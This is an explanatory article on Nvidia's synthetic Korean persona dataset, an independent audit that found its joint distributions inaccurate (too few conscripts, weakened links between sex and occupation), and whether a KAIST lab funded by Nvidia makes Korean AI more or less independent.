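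The model in the second step is a probabilistic graphical model, a set of attributes with links that show how they depend on each other. To draw an attribute, the program looks up the values it has already drawn for the attributes linked to it. Suppose it has drawn a woman born in 1954. If first names are linked to sex and birth year, it picks from names common among girls born then, such as Young-sook. Without that link, she could just as easily get a name that became popular in the 1990s.

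Nvidia had a good reason not to have a language model supply the facts. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that when Nvidia tried this for the American dataset, the model did not reproduce even the age distribution. Meyer and Corneil also warn against drawing every attribute separately, which could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

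### Who has used it

The dataset's best-known Korean user is LG AI Research. Jie reported that LG used the dataset in developing its K-Exaone 2.5 model. It is unclear how much of the data LG used or at which stage of training, so the model's quality is not evidence for or against the dataset.

Nvidia's published examples mostly involve the American and Japanese versions. During Nemotron 3 Super's training, one language model played a customer with an American persona while another practiced using tools to help. The Japanese company NTT DATA used Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. That gain came from the whole set of synthetic examples, so it doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

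In *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, the social scientists Song and Hong (2026) searched all million records in the Korean dataset for mentions of online video, social media, games, digital reading and audio. Among people under 30, 49.4% of the records mentioned at least one of these besides video, compared with 2.3% among those aged 70 and over. Older Koreans probably do use these services less, but Song and Hong did not measure real use, so their result cannot show whether Gemma exaggerated the difference.

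### Marginal and joint distributions

A marginal distribution shows how one attribute is spread over a population, such as the share of people who are men. A joint distribution shows how two or more attributes occur together, such as the share who are both men and welders. A dataset can match the population on every marginal distribution and still have inaccurate joint distributions.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, half are men and ten are welders, nine of them men. A program that draws each person's sex and job independently would make 10% of the men and 10% of the women welders.

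| | Real town | Sex and job drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Male welders | 9 | 5 |
| Female welders | 1 | 5 |
| Men in other jobs | 41 | 45 |
| Women in other jobs | 49 | 45 |
| All men | 50 | 50 |
| All welders | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows match, so anyone who checked only the totals would approve the synthetic town.

Cramér's V measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest possible. To calculate it, take each cell of the joint table, subtract the count expected if the attributes were independent, square the difference and divide by the expected count. The sum of these is called chi-squared (χ²). Then

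V = √(χ² / (n × k))

where n is the number of people and k is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. In the real town, each of the four cells differs from its expected count by 4, so χ² is 16/5 + 16/5 + 16/45 + 16/45, or about 7.1. With n = 100 and k = 1, V is 0.27. In the synthetic town, it is 0.

V can be only 0.27 even when nine out of ten welders are men, because most men are not welders and knowing someone's sex does little to predict whether they weld. Real populations often have values in this range, and comparing two values of V is more useful than judging one alone.

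### What the audit found

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), Joonhyung Bae, a researcher at KAIST, checked all one million records in the Korean dataset against public Korean sources.

The dataset matches official figures very closely on sex, province and age. The share of men differs from the official figure by 0.06 percentage points, and the provinces' shares differ by the same amount on average. Education is less accurate, with the share of people holding bachelor's degrees 7.1 points too high. There are also small errors among the very old. Every province has too many 99-year-old men, and some have none at certain ages between 90 and 97.

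Bae then tested six combinations of attributes by dividing each combination's V in the dataset by its V in an outside reference, and flagged those with a ratio below 0.7.

| Attributes | V in the dataset | V in the reference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 | Flagged |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 | Failed |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 | Flagged, depending on how jobs are classified |
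| Sex, age and being in the labor force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 | Passed |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 | Passed |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 | Passed |

The dataset does well on names. Old-fashioned names such as Young-ja and Soon-ja belong to 14% of its people born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007. Bae had expected names and marital status to pass and included them to show that the method does not fail everything.

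In the dataset, field of study has the weakest link to occupation. Bae compared the dataset with a government survey of 11,823 recent graduates of four-year universities. In the survey, 83% of education graduates had professional jobs, a category that includes teaching, compared with 40% in the dataset. For computing graduates, the figures were 65% and 26%. In the dataset, 44% of engineering graduates are office clerks, compared with 19% in the survey. Some difference is expected because the survey covers people less than two years after graduation, while the dataset includes graduates of all ages. But the gaps for education, computing and health graduates grew when Bae looked only at people aged 23 to 26.

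The dataset includes far too few young men in military service. Most South Korean men have to serve, usually in their early twenties, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are in service at any time. In the dataset, the share is 1.1% at ages 19 to 25 and stays between 1.1% and 1.7% up to age 50, peaking in the early thirties. The youngest age groups don't match exactly, but even if nobody aged 23 to 25 served, Bae's estimate would put about 15% of men aged 19 to 25 in service. Nvidia may have included career soldiers and left out conscripts, which would explain why the share changes so little with age.

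The dataset's association between sex and occupation is too weak, but still present. The table shows women's share of some large job groups, with jobs classified by Bae's main method.

| Job group | Dataset | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators and drivers | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Elementary jobs, such as cleaning | 42.7% | 51.4% |
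| Clerks | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |

Bae describes this as flattening toward equal numbers of men and women. That fits the machine operators but not the clerks, who go from a slight majority of women to a clear majority of men. By the counts in Bae's table, women make up about 44% of all the dataset's workers, and the share of women in most of the groups has moved toward that figure, as happens when a model makes a person's job depend too little on sex.

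Bae lists Gemma's tendencies as one possible cause. They probably don't explain the job figures, because in the process Meyer and Corneil describe, the probabilistic model determines the job before Gemma generates any text. Nvidia has released software for building such models, with an American example, which may make the cause easier to find.

### How reliable the audit is

The conclusion about sex and occupation depends on how Bae classified the jobs. The dataset has 2,120 different free-text job titles, while the official tables use nine broad groups. Bae wrote a program that sorted titles by matching words, but it placed only 25 of 35 official class names correctly. Three language models and then Bae reviewed 757 of the titles. With Bae's corrected list, the ratio rose from 0.58 to just above the threshold, at 0.71 or 0.73 depending on how Bae treated the titles not on the list.

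The rise makes sense, because sorting mistakes mix men's and women's jobs together and make the association look weaker than it is. For the same reason, one of Bae's robustness checks is weak evidence against the dataset. Bae reassigned up to 20% of the job titles at random, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 every time, but random errors tend to lower the ratio anyway.

Bae's corrections also have limits, because Bae was the only human reviewer and could see the programs' answers before deciding. As a next step, Bae recommends adding a second reviewer who can't see those answers, which would make the list more trustworthy.

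Bae acknowledges that the threshold of 0.7 is a rule of thumb, so a change from 0.58 to 0.71 matters less than the labels "flagged" and "passed" suggest. The percentages are better evidence. With the corrected list, women are still 29% of machine operators, three times the official share. Official figures for the nine groups changed by at most 2.9 points over the three years Bae checked, so Nvidia's choice of year does not explain a gap of nearly 20 points.

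The dataset can also pass a test despite large errors, because V measures the strength of a pattern and not its shape. It passed the labor force test with a ratio of 1.09, yet 44% of its men aged 60 and over are in the labor force, compared with 58% in the official figures. For young men, the dataset's rate is 16 points higher than the official one. The actual gap for young men may be larger, because Bae counted the dataset's job-seekers as outside the labor force, while official statistics count them as inside it.

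Bae also gives two different figures for unmarried people. In the basic comparison, their share of the dataset is 9.3 percentage points too low, but in the test by sex the gap is only 2 to 3 points. This is probably because the reference populations differ. The test by sex covers only adults aged 19 and over, as the dataset does, so its smaller gap is likely the fairer measure.

The results for field of study and military service are more reliable. Mistakes in sorting job titles also affect the comparison with graduates, but they would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 0.34. The military figures come from a separate field in the dataset, so they don't depend on how job titles were sorted.

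### Whether Nvidia warned its users

In Nvidia's defense, it disclosed the problem in the dataset's documentation. It wrote that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, and that the model leaves out their combined effects. The company attributed this omission to gaps in public data and the practical limits of such models. Many developers publish far less. Bae used Nvidia's statement to decide what to test.

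But Nvidia's statement describes a smaller problem than the one Bae found. A model without combined effects can still get each simple association right. For example, it could correctly show that few women operate machines and that many engineering graduates do, and be wrong only about how many female engineering graduates do. Bae found errors in the simple associations. Even a careful reader of the statement would not have expected women's share of machine operators to be three times too high, or known that the military data had a problem.

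Bae took the correct figures for sex and occupation from a public KOSIS table, so a lack of public data doesn't excuse that error either.

Nvidia has also described the datasets in stronger terms, calling every persona "demographically accurate" in the tutorial that Hugging Face published at the release. Only the collection can be accurate in this sense, because it can contain too many female crane drivers even though any one of them is possible. Meyer and Corneil wrote that the correlations between attributes are "statistically faithful", which Bae's results contradict for Korean occupations. Greco and colleagues were more careful in September, warning that this kind of sampling does not guarantee a match with a real population.

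### Which uses the errors affect

The errors matter least when a developer only wants varied seeds for generated text, which the personas can provide even if too many of the machine operators are women. Some developers might prefer that mix because it keeps a model from learning that only men do such jobs. Bae recommends the dataset for testing software and varying prompts. The errors also don't affect an agent with a persona in its prompt, since the agent uses only one.

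Missing groups are a bigger problem for training data. Korea has about a million men aged 19 to 22 among roughly 43 million adults, so a representative sample of a million adults would include about 6,000 men of that age in military service. At the dataset's rate, it would include fewer than 300. Dialogues based on the dataset would rarely mention army leave or returning to university after discharge, which are ordinary subjects for young Koreans. A developer who knew about the gap could fix it by adding conscripts.

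Nvidia's tutorial recommends filtering the dataset for specific people, such as health workers on Jeju island, but Bae found that 89,215 records belong to groups of fewer than five people with the same sex, age band, province, education and occupation. A developer can take an example from such a group, but it is too small for calculating meaningful percentages.

The dataset is least suitable as a substitute for surveying real people. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Howard Kim and Keuntae Cho gave about 8,000 of the personas to each of two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and an earlier K-Exaone model, and had the models answer questions from a national media survey as those people. The results differed from the real survey's figures by 14 to 19 percentage points on average.

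The models also contributed to the error, because the two made different mistakes with the same personas. Gemini relied on stereotypes about age, while K-Exaone seemed to agree too readily. Kim and Cho cut the error to between 4 and 5 points by using 30% of the real answers to correct the synthetic ones, but those real answers alone gave an error of only 3.6 points. The corrected personas helped only when there were fewer than several hundred real respondents.

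None of the three studies of the Korean dataset assessed whether Gemma's Korean reads naturally. Naturalness matters more for Hyunwoo Kim's new lab than the number of female machine operators in the dataset, because the lab's data is supposed to teach models good Korean.

### What a future Korean dataset should publish

Most of these problems would have been easy to find before release. If the lab's million samples involve invented people, it could publish the following checks with them:

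- Joint tables for the attributes that users are likely to combine, next to the official figures. V is a useful summary, but the tables should also show the largest gaps, because the labor force test passed despite errors of more than 10 points.
- A list of the assumptions behind each attribute, in a form that software can read. Bae suggests naming the factors that influence the attribute, the source of the figures, and whether anyone has checked the joint distribution or only the totals.
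- Official occupation codes alongside the free-text job titles. With these, Bae would not have needed to sort 2,120 titles, and the verdict on sex and occupation would not depend on one person's choices.
- Tests of basic facts about Korean life, written by people who know the country. A rule that about a quarter of men aged 19 to 22 should be in service would have caught the military error at once.
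- The same tables before and after filtering, which can unbalance a balanced set of people, as Greco and colleagues warn.
- Ratings of a random sample of the text by at least two native speakers working separately, with the rate at which they agreed. They should also check that the text fits the person's age, job and region.

The lab could produce the tables in a few days from public data. Bae spent about $14 on outside AI services for the entire audit. The ratings would take longer, but the lab already expects to spend most of its effort checking quality, so publishing the results would add little work.

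## Whether the lab makes Korean AI more or less independent

Sovereign AI is the policy aim of having a country control the data, models and computing its AI depends on. People disagree about which of these must be domestic, so it helps to split the idea into six parts: training data, models, chips, data centers, skilled people, and legal control (who could lawfully cut off or change a system).

A project can make a country more independent in one part of AI and less independent in another. Suppose a Korean hospital wants a model to summarize patients' records and is considering three options.

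| | ChatGPT, as an online service | LG's K-Exaone on Nvidia GPUs in Korea | Nemotron, adapted to Korean, on Korean chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly foreign | Korean and foreign | Mostly foreign |
| Model | American | Korean | American, with Korean changes |
| Chips | Foreign | American | Korean design |
| Data center | Usually abroad | Korea | Korea |
| People who could rebuild it | Abroad | Korea | Partly in Korea |
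| Who could cut it off | OpenAI or the US government | Nobody quickly, but the US could block new chips | Nobody quickly |

K-Exaone is the only Korean model of the three, but the hospital would still depend on Nvidia for more chips if it used it. If the hospital used Nemotron, an American model from Nvidia, it would have its own copy of the weights and could keep using them even if Nvidia stopped releasing models.

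The KAIST lab plans a fourth combination, in which it will produce Korean data, train Korean researchers and adapt an American model, using American chips in Korean data centers.

Some Korean researchers care more about what a model can do than about where its parts come from. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said a sovereign model has to be reasonably intelligent and suit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). A well-adapted Nemotron could meet much of that definition, but it would not meet the government's.

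### Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model Project

The Independent AI Foundation Model Project is the state competition that began in 2025 with five consortia. The science ministry lends the teams GPUs, tests their models and eliminates the weakest. It plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

The ministry's rule on foreign components mainly concerns weights. A team has to design its model and train its weights from scratch, so a fine-tuned foreign model does not count. In January 2026 the ministry removed NAVER Cloud, whose model used an image-reading component with weights from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also removed NC AI for scoring too low, and then changed the rules to admit the startup Motif Technologies.

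The rule allows foreign chips and data, so a model trained on Nvidia's data with Nvidia's chips can still count as independent. The ministry gives the teams Nvidia B200s, and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the project would use its Nemotron datasets and NeMo, its software for training models. LG planned to use both for Exaone, along with Nvidia's latest GPUs and its TensorRT-LLM software for running models, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 젠슨 황 만난 LG·SKT·업스테이지…독자 AI 2차전 변수될까*.

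A Korean version of Nemotron from the KAIST lab would not qualify for the national project, because it would start from Nvidia's weights. The lab's datasets could probably help the project's teams, though, since the teams can already use Nvidia's datasets. Hyunwoo Kim's decision to publish data before models therefore fits the project fairly well.

On 18 August the ministry announced the results of the second evaluation. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated. The scores below come from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

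| Test | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean government benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

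Motif objected to its elimination. Its model had scored 47 on the international index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The company complained that the scoring formula had cut its 16-point lead over LG to about four. The lead shrank because the ministry converted the 100-point index to a score out of 25. Motif had better questions about what the experts had based their scores on and whether users knew which company's model they were testing. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand and that practical use also mattered. The objection did not change the result, and the same three teams were still in the competition in October.

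Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that a foreign index should count for no more than 20–30% of the total, because otherwise the state would be spending its budget to climb a foreign leaderboard. The index's weight in the second evaluation, 25%, was already within that range.

Korean models are still well behind the leaders. On 18 November Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, put the best Korean model at 47 on the same index, the best Chinese model at 60 and the best American model at 63, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. The 47 matches Motif's score in August, so Korea's best model on this index was apparently the one the ministry had dropped.

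Few Koreans use the domestic models either. In October, about 91% of AI app users in Korea used ChatGPT. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that many Korean workplaces still rely on open models from China (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). If the KAIST lab's work led some of them to switch to Nemotron, they would still depend on a foreign supplier.

### A larger project that also needs Nvidia

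The government now plans a separate "frontier AI" project, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment plus private money. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said it was unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies, but thought Korea could come close to China's best open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. He also said that about 1,000 GPUs per team would not be enough to catch up.

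According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha criticized the plan at a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, warning that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become a privileged monopoly. Bae answered that the ministry had opened the project to new applicants to avoid favoring particular companies and had not settled the legal structure.

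이 (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the 2027 budget passed and to choose a recipient around February. The budget went to a full session of the National Assembly on 2 December. A day later, industry and academic figures urged the government to buy Korean AI as well as pay for its development, 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

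Most of the frontier money is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. Even the service meant to bring Korean models to the public depends on Nvidia. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, described a 250-billion-won program called "AI for Everyone", which will offer chatbots and agents based on Korean models to up to 10 million users a day. The program's budget includes rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200s.

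The KAIST lab expects $250 million of computing over five years, less than a tenth of the planned spending on Vera Rubin chips. But that is $50 million a year, nearly as much as the support for each team in the national competition. The ministry values its GPU support at about 40 billion won per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, a rate of $50–60 million a year at 2026 exchange rates.

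### Nvidia's other deals in Korea

The lab is one of the smallest parts of Nvidia's business in Korea. The table gives the status of the main deals as of early December 2026.

| Announced | Buyer or partner | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Korean government | Over 50,000 GPUs | First 13,000 assigned to three cloud companies |
| October 2025 | Samsung, SK and Hyundai | About 50,000 GPUs each | Nvidia reaffirmed the overall plan in November 2026 |
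| October 2025 | NAVER Cloud | Over 60,000 GPUs | As above |
| June 2026 | SK | Joint memory development and a gigawatt-scale AI cloud | Expanded in July into a plan worth over $500 billion |
| June 2026 | LG, Hyundai and Doosan | Data centers, robots and vehicles | Agreements signed or announced |
| June 2026 | NAVER | 55 megawatts at Sejong in 2027 | Replaced by the July plan |
| July 2026 | NAVER and the investor Brookfield | 200 megawatts at Sejong, roughly 100,000 GPUs | Planned |

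The October 2025 orders add up to the 260,000 GPUs that Korean officials often mention. Neither Nvidia nor the ministry appears to have published how many have been delivered. Some state-owned Nvidia chips are clearly in use, since researchers have been applying for time on them, but most of the 260,000 may not have arrived yet. In June, Bae said Nvidia had promised Korea top priority for Vera Rubin chips, according to 안, 서 and 설 (2026), in *'러브샷' 의기투합 배경훈-젠슨 황…"한국 AI 기회 잡아야" [종합]*.

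NAVER has moved closest to Nvidia. In June it agreed to use Nemotron 3 Ultra to improve its HyperCLOVA X model, according to Nam (2026), in *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean firms during CEO's Seoul swing*. It also became the first Korean member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that help develop Nvidia's open models, according to NVIDIA's *Seoul Purpose*. Five months earlier, the ministry had removed NAVER from the national project over a foreign component, so NAVER no longer had an independence rule to follow.

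NAVER and Nvidia both call the Sejong site sovereign infrastructure, which is true of the building and its operator but not of the chips. NAVER's founder, Lee Hae-jin, presented the partnership as a model for other countries that want their own AI, so NAVER evidently thinks a country can have sovereign AI while buying from Nvidia.

Korea also has some power over Nvidia, because SK hynix makes much of the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia quoted Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying that the company could not have built today's AI supercomputers without it. This makes a sudden break between Nvidia and Korea less likely, but it doesn't help a university much, because SK hynix would be negotiating for itself.

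### How CUDA kept developers on Nvidia chips

Nvidia released CUDA, its programming platform, in 2007. Until then, anyone who wanted a GPU to do scientific calculations had to write them as graphics operations. CUDA let programmers write ordinary code instead. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, a programmer writes the instruction for adding one pair, and the GPU applies it to all the pairs, many thousands at a time.

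CUDA is free, but Nvidia supports it only on its own GPUs. Nvidia later added libraries of fast, ready-made routines, including one for neural networks in 2014. Researchers built PyTorch, now the most common software for developing AI models, on top of these libraries. Most AI developers therefore never write CUDA code, but the software they use depends on it. As more people used CUDA, they found more of its bugs, shared more code and taught it to more students, which gave other developers more reason to choose it.

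This is lock-in, in which leaving a supplier costs so much that customers stay even when alternatives are better. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Nvidia GPUs and a competitor's chips would do the same work for 20% less. If converting and testing its software costs $300,000, the company needs 18 months to recover the money, and a cautious manager may not switch. A company that spends $100 million a year would save $20 million a year, so it would recover even a $5 million conversion cost in three months.

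Lock-in is therefore strongest for small users, such as university labs. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon alongside Nvidia's. Switching is easier than it was a decade ago, because AMD offers a tool that converts much CUDA code to run on its GPUs, and PyTorch supports them. Code that programmers have tuned by hand for one chip is usually the hardest to move.

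### Do free models and data work the same way?

Critics argue that Nvidia is repeating the strategy with Nemotron. Digital Today (2026), a Korean technology news site, made the case in April, after Nvidia released its Korean personas. Its argument has three premises:

1. Nvidia's free models, data and tools run best on Nvidia hardware.
2. Using them makes it more expensive to leave Nvidia.
3. That dependence conflicts with sovereign AI.

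There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for the models. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president who leads research, said in a lecture at Seoul National University that the company had designed Nemotron 3's expert layers around a system that lets 72 GPUs read one another's memory. Nvidia also designed its method of training with 4-bit numbers to suit its Blackwell chips. Catanzaro was open about the commercial purpose, saying that progress in AI gives Nvidia a chance to grow.

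But a model that runs best on Nvidia chips can still run on others. The weights are numbers that an engineer can convert to another format. The other chip's software has to support every operation in the model, and a small chip company might take longer to support Nemotron's Mamba layers because they are less common than attention layers. The model may also run more slowly on the other chip, though that may not matter to a hospital that needs a few thousand summaries a day.

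Using Nvidia's data does not tie a developer to its chips. The company's Korean personas are text that a developer can train on with any chip, and their license allows commercial use. The KAIST lab's million samples should be just as portable. Nvidia's tools do create that dependence. TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia GPUs, so a company that builds its service around it will have to replace it before switching to another company's chips.

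The second premise therefore depends on what a company uses from Nvidia. LG AI Research is a useful test because it has used Nvidia's Korean personas and also worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company. In 2025, after about seven months of tests, it approved FuriosaAI's chip for running Exaone. Using Nvidia's data does not seem to make it harder to choose a Korean chip. LG's planned use of NeMo and TensorRT-LLM is more likely to, especially once its engineers have spent a few years with them.

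Korean companies depended on Nvidia long before the lab existed. Downloading a free Korean dataset will hardly make a company more dependent if it already has tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. The lab could have more influence on students and startups that have not yet chosen their tools.

A more serious risk is that Korean companies stop training their own models. Digital Today warned that NAVER, Kakao and LG would have to weigh the convenience of adapting Nemotron against long-term dependence. If a company spent several years only adapting existing models, its pretraining specialists would probably leave. If Nvidia then published fewer models or adopted a stricter license, the company would have old weights but no team able to build a replacement. The lab might add to this risk by making Nemotron better at Korean.

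The national project offers some protection because it pays teams to keep training models from scratch. Ryu said in October that the goal was still an independent model, and the ministry plans to keep supporting the two finalists after February, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the definition of sovereignty. If sovereignty requires every part to be Korean, the dependence clearly conflicts with it, but so do the government's own GPU purchases. A more practical definition is that Korea should be able to keep its AI running if a foreign company or government turned against it. Downloaded weights and datasets pass that test, and installed GPUs mostly do too. An export ban would not switch them off, though Korea would struggle to repair or replace them.

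Nvidia's promise of priority supply is worth less under this definition because the company must obey American export rules. The lab's own access to computing is even less secure, because KAIST will not own the chips and whoever pays for its hours on them could stop.

### How far Korean chips offer an alternative

FuriosaAI and Rebellions are the best-known Korean companies that design AI chips. Both make NPUs (chips designed only for AI), mainly for inference, or running a trained model. Neither company offers a realistic substitute for Nvidia's chips for training large models.

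FuriosaAI's main chip, RNGD, has 48 gigabytes of memory and uses about 180 watts, far less than Nvidia's large data-center GPUs. In LG's tests, it did 2.25 times as much work per watt as the GPUs LG compared it with. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD cards in January 2026. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science ministry praised Upstage in August for working with FuriosaAI on Korean AI hardware.

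Rebellions merged in 2024 with Sapeon, a chip company set up by SK Telecom. Its newer chip, Rebel-Quad, has 144 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as FuriosaAI's RNGD, so it is better suited to large models. Samsung manufactures Rebel-Quad in Korea. FuriosaAI also designs its chips in Korea, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

The memory on these chips roughly indicates which Nemotron models they could run. At 16 bits per weight, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's 30 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit on one Rebel-Quad or two RNGD cards. Nemotron 3 Ultra takes up about 1.1 terabytes and would need at least 8 Rebel-Quads or 23 RNGD cards, plus memory for the text it is processing.

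Minister Bae said in June that GPUs are mainly for training and that Korean NPUs would play an important part in inference. The NPUs had sold mostly to the public sector, and he expected them to start proving useful to private customers during 2026. Orders for them are still small compared with Nvidia's. FuriosaAI's 4,000 cards were less than 2% of the number of GPUs Nvidia plans for Korea, and each card is less powerful than a large GPU. The 2027 budget gives a total of about 796 billion won to AI data centers, physical AI and AI chips, around a fifth of its allocation for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

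Korean NPUs could nonetheless suit much of the KAIST lab's work, because generating synthetic documents, scoring them with a judge model and testing agents are all inference. But the lab's free computing time is on Nvidia hardware, so it has little reason to try other hardware.

### The lab's answer to its critics

Hyunwoo Kim, the lab's head, has argued that building Korea's research ability matters more than keeping foreign competitors out, EconoTimes reported in November. Kim also thinks the lab's data should serve many models, not just Nemotron. If Kim is right, the data could help LG, SK Telecom and Upstage as much as Nvidia.

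Releasing the data openly is a good answer to the concern about dependence on data, because a file that anyone can use cannot lock anyone in. Foreign companies can also train on it, which will make their models better at Korean and benefit Korean users. But open release gives up a possible advantage, since OpenAI and Alibaba could download the samples too and, with more GPUs and engineers, might gain more from them than a Korean startup would. A Korea-only license would prevent some of that, but would be hard to enforce and would discourage researchers abroad from checking or improving the data.

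Kim's answer is also fairly strong on training people, because a researcher who learns to build and filter a large dataset can use that skill at any company. An industry official quoted by Digital Today found it troubling that a foreign company had reconstructed Korean data and given it back to Korea. A dataset made by Korean researchers at KAIST would partly address that complaint, even with Nvidia paying for it.

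In chips and computing, the lab makes Korea slightly more dependent, or at least no less so. This effect is small compared with that of a 200-megawatt data center.

The lab will probably make Korea a little more independent in data and skills, provided it publishes what it has promised and Korean teams can use the results freely. Kim could check the claim that the data will serve many models by testing the first dataset on K-Exaone and Upstage's Solar as well as Nemotron. If the data improved only Nemotron, or if the lab's code worked only with Nvidia's tools, the critics would have a much better case. A test on FuriosaAI or Rebellions chips would also be useful, though another sponsor would probably have to provide them.
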